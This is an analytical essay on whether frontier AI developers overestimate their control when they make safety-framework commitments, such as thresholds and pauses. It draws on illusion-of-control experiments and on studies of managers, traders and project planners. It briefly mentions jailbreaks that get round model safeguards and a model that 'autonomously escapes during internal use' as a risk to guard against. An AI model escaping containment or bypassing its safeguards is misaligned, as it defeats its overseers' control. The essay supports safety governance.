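# Overconfidence about control in frontier AI safety plans

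## What safety plans promise and what overestimating control means

Overconfidence about control is the belief that one's choices affect an outcome more than they do. Psychologists call it the illusion of control and first studied it in games of chance. It matters for AI safety because the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published plans for noticing danger, adding safeguards and, if necessary, stopping. A company that overestimates its control over any of these steps will rely on its plan when the plan is failing.

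### Developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's is based on computing power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definition still fits.

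A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of them as of December 2025. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This makes it an external evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. The most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for a set response. All twelve describe safeguards on release. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development, though these counts don't measure how firm each promise is.

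### One commitment from threshold to pause

Most frameworks centre on conditional commitments, also called if-then commitments, which are promises to act in a stated way if a stated condition is met. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer, gives a detailed example. It addresses the worry that an AI model could replace the expert adviser a would-be attacker lacks. The threshold is therefore the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

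The ideal test would recruit determined people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment and the model, and see whether they build a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because a success would produce a real weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, or sets of chemistry and biology questions, which are far cheaper but easier than the real job. A model that fails the questions probably cannot do the real job, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Even a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's best performance, because a different prompt or an extra tool can reveal an ability they missed. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

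The "then" part has two requirements. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. The first requirement was still an unsolved problem when the primer appeared, because users kept finding "jailbreaks", dialogue patterns that get a model to break its rules. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release nor store the model until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. A pause trigger is a condition under which a developer says it will stop or delay training or release.

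### From voluntary policy to legal duty

The first framework took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The company admitted that this involved "building the airplane while flying it". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). State laws followed, starting with California's in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New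 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has since become the third state with such a law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The California law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to the company. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, but the law does not fix where they lie. The developer must follow the current version but may change it whenever it chooses, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's lawmakers copied these framework requirements from California.

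### Actual and perceived control

Actual control is how far a decision maker's choices change the outcome. One simple way to put a number on it is to compare the chance of the outcome with and without the action:

actual control = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not)

Perceived control is how much a decision maker believes an action would change the chance of an outcome. Overconfidence in control is the amount by which this believed change exceeds the real one. Suppose a serious accident has a 10% chance of happening if a company carries on. Its leaders believe a stop order would cut the chance to 1%, but it would actually cut it to 7%. They perceive nine percentage points of control and have three, so their overconfidence is six points.

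Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control can make a large difference only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They distinguish technical control, which is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which requires somebody to have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company needs both, because a working off switch gives it very little actual control if nobody dares to use it.

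Overconfidence in control is different from general optimism, though the two are easily confused. Someone who puts the chance of an accident at 1% whether or not the company acts may be far too optimistic, but perceives no control. A pessimist can also be badly overconfident in control. For example, a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if others lead the field, and at 10% if the founder's own company leads, is claiming 40 percentage points of influence over the outcome.

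Setting error margins too narrow is a different mistake from overestimating control. A forecaster may be 90% sure that a model will cross a threshold between March and June, even though such ranges have contained the right answer only half the time. The forecaster is overestimating the precision of the estimate, which need not involve any belief about influence. The two mistakes are linked in practice, because a developer that trusts its test results too much will leave too small a buffer and then believe it can act in time when it cannot.

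A bad outcome does not prove that the judgement behind it was bad. If a well-run project carries a real 3% risk, about three in every hundred such projects will end in an accident, and their managers may have understood the odds correctly. An overconfident company can also go years without an accident through luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge a decision by whether the record shows that those responsible disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing.

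A company can break a safety promise without having overestimated its control. If it pledged to pause while privately expecting to continue, it may have judged its control accurately and been insincere. It may also have foreseen the commercial pressure that led it to break the promise, or new facts may have made dropping the promise reasonable. Showing overconfidence requires evidence of what people believed at the time and a separate measure of how much control they had.

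### The system, the rivals and the company's later self

A developer may think it controls the AI system, its rivals' behaviour or its own future decisions, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Controlling the AI system includes containing it, which means keeping it within the computers, networks and permissions it was given. Anthropic's 2023 policy already listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks to guard against. Control also includes the safeguards meant to keep users from getting dangerous help from the system.

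A pause by one company slows only that company, as Rosenbacke and colleagues stress. How much it reduces the danger to everyone else depends on what competitors do in the meantime. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's argument, made when it overhauled its policy in 2026, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company can still hope to lead by example, and the Carnegie Endowment primer raises the prospect of a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safeguards. That hope is a form of perceived control over rivals, and it may be justified or exaggerated.

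A company's control over its own future decisions is the easiest of the three to take for granted. A promise to pause is partly a forecast of what the company's leaders, who may be different people by then, will do with more money at stake and a competitor close behind. Making the promise public makes it harder to back out, even when the company keeps the power to do so. One reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Anthropic's 2026 revision, therefore seems to go too far in objecting that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. But the added difficulty has to be great enough to affect the decision when the time comes, and leaders may misjudge whether it will be.

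### The four links

Any conditional plan depends on four things: a threshold set in the right place, someone noticing when it is crossed, a decision to act, and an action that takes effect. If a riverside town plans to evacuate when the water passes five metres, that mark must be low enough to leave people time to get out. Someone must read the gauge, even at night. The mayor must order the evacuation, even if the last two alarms were false and it is market day, and the road out must still be dry.

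All four links have to hold, so their chances multiply. If each link has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole plan works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A council that put each link at 98% would think the plan works about 92% of the time. Overestimating each link by 8 percentage points would therefore lead it to overestimate the whole plan by about 26. People can miss this when they examine the links one at a time and find each nearly sound.

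A safety framework sets capability thresholds, and the team that tests whether a model has reached them often works for the company that built it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that this creates "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Executives then decide whether to act, which would mean halting their own source of revenue. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Whether the action has its intended effect depends on the AI system, the safeguards and, where the aim is to make the world safer, the company's rivals.

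The town could wire a siren to the gauge so that the warning no longer depended on the mayor's courage. The siren would be a structural check, meaning an arrangement of roles, rules or outside powers that corrects a judgement without relying on whoever made it to doubt it.

### What the evidence can show

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets how much control participants have, sometimes at zero, and then asks how much they thought they had. This measures the gap between perceived and actual control more directly than any other method, although participants usually play for small stakes and don't run companies. Studies of managers, traders and project planners involve more relevant people, but researchers have to infer their actual control from results. Accident inquiries can find memos and testimony from before the event, which are good evidence of what people believed. However, because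 inquiries follow failures, they can't show how often people were just as confident and no failure followed.

There is less evidence about AI developers. A containment incident shows how much control a company had over a system on a given day, but it shows overconfidence only if there is also evidence of what the company expected. A company might withdraw a promise because its forecast was wrong, because it never meant the promise, or because it sensibly changed its mind. Evidence from other industries can show that a check improved judgement there, but not whether it would do so in an AI company.

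Published frameworks are the most plentiful source of evidence about what leaders believe, but they are weak evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's primer uses an invented commitment partly because commercial and legal aims can shape the wording of a corporate policy. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes the frameworks somewhat more credible, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also gives lawyers a reason to choose wording that is hard to prove false.

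Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, contains a plain commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer and helped develop the idea behind such policies, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause had been "not a core goal". The LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts are recollections offered after the policy had changed, and both may be honest. The published wording doesn't show which view the leadership held in 2023. Internal forecasts from that year would be better evidence, as would a budget or rehearsal for a halt in training, since a company that expects to stop has reason to prepare for it.

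## Experiments on how people judge their own control

Players have no control over a game of chance, so any control they perceive is a mistake. The American psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) named this mistake in *The Illusion of Control* and defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the true odds justify. She suspected that people do this when a game of chance looks like a game of skill, so she ran six studies that added features of skilled contests to games of chance. In one, participants cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In another, they played an unfamiliar game with or without practice. Her measures of confidence moved in the predicted direction in all six studies.

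*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known of Langer's six experiments, a lottery among office workers. Each $1 ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. The experimenter let 27 people choose their card and gave 26 others a card matched to a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked each person what price they would sell their ticket back for. The people who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and those who had been given one asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

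People may ask a high price for a lottery ticket they picked without believing it has better odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that people may have liked a ticket because it showed a favourite player. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won.

In Langer's sixth study, some participants learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over three days, and others learned all three at once. She then offered everyone a swap for a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had received their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group also said they were more confident of winning. This is better evidence of a mistaken belief than the refusal to swap, since collecting the numbers over days could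 make anyone fond of a ticket.

### Buttons, lights and medicines

Most people judge their control by acting and watching what happens. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson designed a task to study this. Students pressed a button or left it alone, watched whether a green light came on, and afterwards estimated how much control they had. The experimenters set the chances of the light coming on with and without a press, so they knew how much control each student had. If the light came on 75% of the time whether or not they pressed, the students had no control, however often pressing seemed to work.

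Students who were not depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often or when they wanted it to. They could also underestimate their control over outcomes they did not want. Depressed students were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments. This result became famous as "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people judge their own influence more accurately than others do.

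The 1979 result has not held up. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the task with about 250 online workers and 134 students. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes the procedure. Each person played 40 rounds. Two groups had no control over the light, which came on in a quarter of the rounds for one group and three quarters for the other. A third group had some control. Among the students, depression made little difference to estimates of control. Among the online workers, the more depressed participants overestimated their control, the opposite of what the 1979 study found.

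People have repeatedly overestimated their control in experiments, but the link with depression failed to replicate. In *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, for instance, patients and non-patients misjudged their control to a similar degree, which the researchers took as a sign that the illusion is robust.

How often an outcome occurs strongly affects how much control people think they have over it. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* gives the example of people who press one of two keys to make a happy face appear. They report some control if the face appears 75% of the time whichever key they press, and little or none if it appears 25% of the time, although they have no control in either case.

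This mistake is easy to make. Suppose someone presses the button in 32 of 40 rounds, and the light follows 24 of those presses. It also comes on in 6 of the 8 rounds without a press. The rate is 75% in both cases, so the button does nothing. But the person has seen the light follow a press 24 times and has only 8 rounds without a press for comparison.

People who act more often tend to feel more in control. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, participants decided whether to give a medicine to a series of fictitious patients, most of whom would have recovered anyway. The medicine had no effect, so the correct rating of its effect was zero. Participants without a gambling disorder gave it an average of 57, and those with one gave it 71. Participants who gave the medicine more often also rated its effect higher, with a correlation of 0.42.

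A careful and modest person could overestimate their control over a random light. In a short run of rounds, the light will sometimes come on slightly more often after a press. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that people's claims of control followed such accidental patterns, and that simulated participants who were sensitive to the patterns, with no other bias, also overestimated their control.

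### The average across studies

In *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), Stefan and David pooled the experiments on what causes the illusion. They found a mean effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in an illusion-inducing condition would score higher than about 73% of people in the comparison condition.

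This number measures how much factors such as involvement or early success shift people's answers, not how far perceived control exceeds actual control. The experiments also measured such different things, from ticket prices to ratings on a scale, that Stefan and David doubted whether they were all studying one phenomenon. And an average of published results will be too high if failures went unpublished. Kühberger and colleagues tried four times in 1995 to repeat the lottery result and failed each time. Clark and Wohl recall that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice.

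### People with a lot of control underestimate it

The main challenge to the idea of a general illusion of control is that the choice of tasks could itself produce the overestimation. *Behavior and illusions* notes that participants in these experiments usually had little or no actual control. When people have no control, any inaccurate estimate is too high. Experiments that test only such cases will therefore find overestimation even if people have no general tendency to overestimate.

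Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, varied how much control people had. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes the task. Participants clicked a mouse to try to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it correctly at 100%. Gino and colleagues found underestimation at high levels of control in all three of their studies. They concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that the error had looked one-sided because researchers had focused on tasks where people had little control.

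A simple formula captures the idea:

J = wC + (1 − w)P

J is the control a person judges they have, and C is their actual control. P is what they would have guessed before seeing any evidence. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how far the evidence moves them from that guess towards the truth. Suppose P is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and w is 0.6. Someone whose actual control is 10 will judge it to be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. Someone whose actual control is 90 will judge it to be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. The first person overestimates their control by 16 points and the second underestimates it by 16, although both reason in the same way.

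Subtracting C from both sides gives the size of the error:

J − C = (1 − w)(P − C)

People overestimate their control whenever it is lower than their prior guess, and the error grows as the evidence gets weaker. If w fell to 0.2, the person whose actual control is 10 would judge it to be 42. A higher prior guess widens the range in which people overestimate, so someone who starts from 80, perhaps after several successes in other ventures, will overestimate any control below 80.

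The weight w can't be the same in every situation. If w were fixed at 0.6 and the prior guess were 50, people whose click always worked would have put their control at 80, but they judged it correctly. Presumably a button that works every time leaves little doubt, so w approaches 1. Moore and Healy had already argued similarly in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that imperfect information can make people overestimate in some tasks and underestimate in others.

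Don Moore states that his co-author Francesca Gino handled all the data files for the 2011 paper and that he never had the raw data. His statement appears in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, an entry on the Many Co-Authors website, where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers. They set up the project after other researchers questioned data in some of her work. Moore also reports a preregistered repeat of the second study, for which the researchers recorded their plan in advance, and says that its results "largely replicate" the original. I would put more weight on that repeat than on the original three studies.

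Under the formula, whether an AI developer's leaders overestimate their control depends on how much control they have, rather than on their personalities. A company has a great deal of control over whether it releases a model and probably much less over what its rivals do. If its leaders started with the same moderate estimate for both, they would underestimate their control over the release and overestimate their influence on rivals. A general warning that leaders overestimate their control would then be wrong about the release.

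Underestimating control does harm too. Collins suggests that in daily life, where people do influence many outcomes, it could be a more serious error than overestimating control. A company that wrongly thought a pause would achieve nothing might never seriously consider one.

### Choice on its own does very little

Langer's lottery experiment suggested that choosing alone makes people feel more likely to win. Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm this and ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from one to six. They bet 21 cents on average whether they chose the number or received it at random. The result was the same throughout the first nine experiments, in which the researchers varied the odds, the questions and the prize, from money to chocolates.

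To check that their measures could detect a sense of control, the researchers ran a version of the experiment in which choosing could improve the odds. When the six numbers had chances of winning that ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosers could pick a better number, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. When all six numbers had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

Something like Langer's effect did appear when participants estimated the chance that a box held a prize. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box 35.6% on average and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. But this gap can arise even if choosing a box doesn't make people more confident in it. A participant might already believe that the middle box has a 40% chance and the other two 30% each. If he can choose, he takes the middle box and reports 40%. If he gets a box at random, he reports 33.3% on average.

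In the last two experiments, the researchers therefore asked some people for their estimates before they had a box. Choosing a box did not strengthen the mistaken beliefs. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0% thought the boxes had unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those given a box at random and 20.7% of those asked before they had one. Superstitious beliefs, such as trust in horoscopes, predicted this error much better than choice did.

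By contrast, *The deployment of personal luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) found that choice raised both people's sense of being lucky and their perceived chance of winning. Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing alone changes very little, but they ask whether the newer experiments attack a straw man. In their view, choice is one of several things that can amplify an existing belief that the game is not purely random. Lottery players, for example, pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. Both sides therefore trace the error to beliefs people bring with them.

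A chief executive's power to make the final decision is therefore not, by itself, a reason to suspect overconfidence in control. The executive's prior beliefs about the options are more useful evidence.

### Early success and the feeling of power

Langer and Roth, also in 1975, tested whether beginner's luck could create a sense of skill. Participants guessed the results of 30 coin tosses while the experimenters secretly fixed the outcomes so that everyone was right 15 times. Some participants had most of their correct guesses early, some had most of them late, and some had them spread evenly. Those who did well early rated their ability to predict a coin toss highest.

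Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated this online with 289 people and found the same pattern, but weaker. Early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than late winners did, and expected about 6 more in the next 100 tosses. Of the five questions, only the one about past guesses showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups after correction for multiple comparisons. The earlier meta-analysis had found a large effect (0.89) for the order of wins and losses, but Eben and colleagues note that this estimate came from just four studies with 312 participants in total.

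FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this repeat as successful and a second one by the same team as mixed. In contrast, *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* found that people felt most control over the task when their success rate rose over time. Early wins may lead people to believe they have natural talent, while later improvement may look like learning. The order of successes is a poor basis for predicting who will be overconfident.

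The effect of power would be more directly relevant to executives. Fast and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who felt more powerful had a stronger illusion of control, a finding that PsyBlog's *Illusion of Control Bias In Psychology* summarizes for general readers. If the finding holds, people's judgement could get worse as they become more senior and their decisions more important. But feeling powerful in an experiment is different from running a company for years. Real power also brings actual control, so a powerful person's higher estimate may be partly correct.

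### Conditions that predict overestimation

The experiments support some predictors much better than others. They are listed here with the best supported first.

- The person has little actual control. This follows from the formula whenever control is below the prior guess, and the mouse-click results fit it.
- The wanted outcome happens often whatever the person does. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, perceived control over a light bulb rose with the frequency of success in two experiments. People who felt more control then carried on for longer as the rewards declined.
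- The person acts nearly every time, and so rarely sees what happens without the action.
- Feedback is sparse or ambiguous, so the prior guess counts for more. The formula implies this, though few of the experiments tested it directly.
- The situation has trappings of skill, such as practice, competition or long involvement. The evidence is mostly Langer's, and choice alone no longer belongs on the list.
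- The person succeeded early or feels powerful. The first effect is small and disputed, and the second needs more testing.

A developer's safeguards can meet several of these conditions at once. Suppose a company applies the same safeguards to every release and no catastrophe has followed. It sees the outcome it wants every time and has no unprotected releases for comparison. The safeguards may be excellent, or the models may not yet have been capable of causing a catastrophe. The company can't tell which from its record, because the record would be the same in both cases.

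### From small stakes to company decisions

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers playing for small sums. Klusowski and colleagues offered a bonus of only 20 cents in some of their lotteries, because earlier work had found the illusion of control more readily at 50 cents than at $5. Economists, who usually pay participants according to their choices, have found little or no sign of it. If larger stakes make people more careful, these results could exaggerate how much executives overestimate their control, since executives also have advisers and time to think.

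Other differences could make executives worse at judging their control. A participant in the button task gets 40 rounds of immediate feedback, whereas a company may have to decide whether to halt a major training run only once, or never. Its leaders may also have reached their positions through a series of successes that were partly due to luck. We can't tell from the experiments which of these influences is stronger. Giving the same tasks to professionals, as researchers have done with traders, removes only the difference in who takes part.

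Researchers can't easily settle the matter outside the laboratory because, as *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out, they almost never know how much control a person actually has there. Nobody can rerun a year of AI development with and without one company's pause. The ratings also can't be used to predict the size of errors in company decisions. A score of 57 for a useless medicine doesn't show by how many percentage points a chief executive would misjudge the effect of a stop order.

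## Studies of managers, traders and project planners

Managers have real influence over their businesses, so researchers can't treat every claim of control as a mistake, as they can when someone claims to control a rigged light. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared executives' ideas about risk with those of decision theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. The executives paid little attention to probabilities and a lot to whether they would hit critical performance targets. They also sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling, because they believed managers can use skill or information to reduce uncertainty, while gamblers can't change their odds. When researchers asked managers directly, 73% saw risk as controllable.

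The executives were partly right, since a company can test a product before launching it, while a gambler can't test a roulette number. But skill gives a company little control over a recession or a rival's better product. March and Shapira did not measure how much control the executives had, so their work shows that the executives thought they had a lot of control, but not that they overestimated it. A general belief that skill can reduce most risks would act as a high prior guess in the formula for judged control.

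### Traders and a chart they could not move

Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, gave a control task to 107 people at four investment banks (52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers). A Bloomberg column reposted by De Palma (2007) in *Illusion of Control* describes what appears to be this task. A line on a screen started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The experimenters told the traders that pressing Z, X or C might affect the line, and afterwards asked how much influence they thought they'd had. Some traders realised that the keys did nothing, while others were convinced they had full control.

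Traders who claimed more control earned less in total, and their managers rated their performance lower. According to the column, they also worked on less profitable desks, but their ratings for risk management were no worse. This is odd, because one would expect an illusion of control to do the most damage there.

The study found a correlation, which experience could explain, since experienced traders may earn more and also have seen enough price charts to recognise a random one. Success does not seem to have caused the illusion, because then the best-paid traders would have claimed the most control. The study couldn't include traders who had already lost their jobs through overconfidence. Still, it shows that some professionals with real money at stake make the same mistake as students pressing a button.

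The same team later warned against explaining every puzzle in finance with a bias. One such puzzle is why banks trade far more than standard economic models predict, which is easy to attribute to overconfidence. In *Noise trading and the management of operational risk*, Willman, Fenton-O’Creevy and colleagues (2006) used data from 118 traders to argue that a trade can be worth making even if it brings no profit, because it can reveal information or build a relationship. They also discuss a theory that traders keep trading because they find it hard to justify inaction to the people whose money they manage. An AI company's leaders could keep developing for a similar reason, since investors can see a new model but may struggle to tell a wise pause from falling behind.

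### Finance chiefs and narrow ranges

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked for a forecast of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, along with low and high figures that the return had a one-in-ten chance each of falling beyond. The range between these figures should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts it did so about 36% of the time.

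The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while a range based on returns from 1950 to 2011 would have been 42.2 points wide. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers asked one group how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and people whose answers were further off did not give narrower ranges. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited responded, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to respond. A separate study of Japanese chief executives also found that about 36% of outcomes fell inside the 80% ranges.

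These results measure precision rather than control, because no finance chief can move the S&P 500 and the survey didn't ask whether they could. People who give overly narrow ranges may not even be the ones who overestimate their control. In 2003, Regner and colleagues found no correlation between such ranges and beliefs such as the illusion of control. The 36% figure therefore doesn't show how often executives overestimate their control.

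In the quarters when expected market volatility was highest, the executives widened their forecast ranges, but not by enough, and the ranges contained the outcome only 23% of the time. If AI developers make the same error, the buffers they leave below capability thresholds will be least adequate when progress is hardest to predict.

### How confident people reach the top

Promotion can favour overconfident managers even though, as CEPR's *managers are miscalibrated* points out, companies and markets penalise bad decisions through prices, pay and governance. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers who take large risks either rise to the top or get fired, while other managers end up in the middle.

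Suppose 20 of a company's 100 managers are overconfident and take big risks. Five of them succeed, post the best results in the company and get the top jobs, and the company fires the other 15. Everyone at the top is now overconfident, although most of the managers were not. The five leaders' record also seems to confirm their judgement, because a board that looks only at its current leaders doesn't see the 15 who took the same risks and failed.

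Ben-David and colleagues found that companies invested more in the years after hiring an overconfident finance chief. They could not conclude that the finance chief caused the increase, since a company that already plans to expand may look for someone bold.

Overconfidence may also have benefits, and a company that removed all its overconfident leaders might lose some good ideas. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh reported in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, both in total and for a given amount of research spending, though only in innovative industries. One of their measures of overconfidence was whether executives held on to stock options that they could have cashed in at a profit. This reflects faith in the company's prospects, which may have little to do with control.

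Shareholders can accept a bold executive's failures because they own shares in many companies, and one success can pay for several losses. People harmed by a catastrophic AI accident have no such protection. Evidence that overconfidence produces patents therefore supports having bold researchers, but does little to justify letting them judge whether a model is safe.

### Projects that cost more and take longer

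Planners' forecasts are easier to check than most beliefs about control, because the final cost eventually becomes known. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared the final cost of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the final investment decision. The table shows some of the 23 project types they studied.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
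|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Only about half of all the projects (5,596) went over budget, but some went far over. IT projects cost 73% more than planned on average, even though fewer than one in five went more than 50% over. A planner who had seen only a few ordinary IT projects could easily underestimate the risk of a large overrun. Actual overruns may be worse, because the researchers used only projects with good written records, and organisations that keep such records probably manage their projects better than most.

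The well-known claim that nine in ten large projects go over budget comes from data on only 258 transport projects in 20 countries. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), which gives this figure, also reports that cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule.

The economist Albert Hirschman saw such errors more favorably, arguing that planners underestimate both the difficulties and the eventual benefits, so their ignorance leads them to start projects that turn out well. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested this on 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits. On average, costs were 53% higher than forecast and benefits were 11% lower.

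A cost overrun doesn't by itself show that planners overestimated their control, because they may only have misjudged the price of steel. It suggests overconfidence about control only when the budget relied on managers to prevent delays or solve problems that were beyond their control.

### Judging a project from the inside

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest of the work would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had all taken at least seven years. He rated Kahneman's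 team slightly below average.

Fox had known about these other teams, yet his own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Like his colleagues, he had considered only their own project. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this the inside view. People who take it treat their problem as unique, build a forecast from their own plan and neglect the record of similar cases. The team knew how many chapters remained and how long the first two had taken, but it did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles that would slow the work.

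The inside view can make a project look more controllable than it is, because a plan lists what the team will do but leaves out most of what will happen to the team. A safety framework is the same kind of plan, and it can't list the ways a test might miss something nobody has thought of.

The team finished eight years later, and the ministry never used the book. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and one story can't show how common the error is. But the story has an advantage over most data on overruns, because the members had little reason to give estimates they didn't believe. The ministry had already agreed to the project, and they gave their estimates in confidence.

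### Honest mistakes and deliberate underestimates

Many planners have a reason to give forecasts they don't believe. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately distort forecasts to get a project approved. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". An engineer who knows the expected cost and reports a lower one is not overconfident.

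Measuring overruns from the final investment decision excludes the low bids that contractors make later to win the work, but not the low estimates that promoters may have given the decision-maker. Incentives can also raise costs once building begins. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) suggests that the parties that cause overruns in nuclear construction are often not the ones that get paid for them, so some parties pay for others' failings.

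Flyvbjerg and Kahneman at first disagreed about which explanation mattered more. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, so 70 years of similar overruns pointed to deception. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that even experts often fail to learn. The finance chiefs' forecasts give this reply some support. The executives could answer anonymously and gained nothing from a narrow range, yet those who expected less volatility than market prices implied almost always made the same error the next time they responded.

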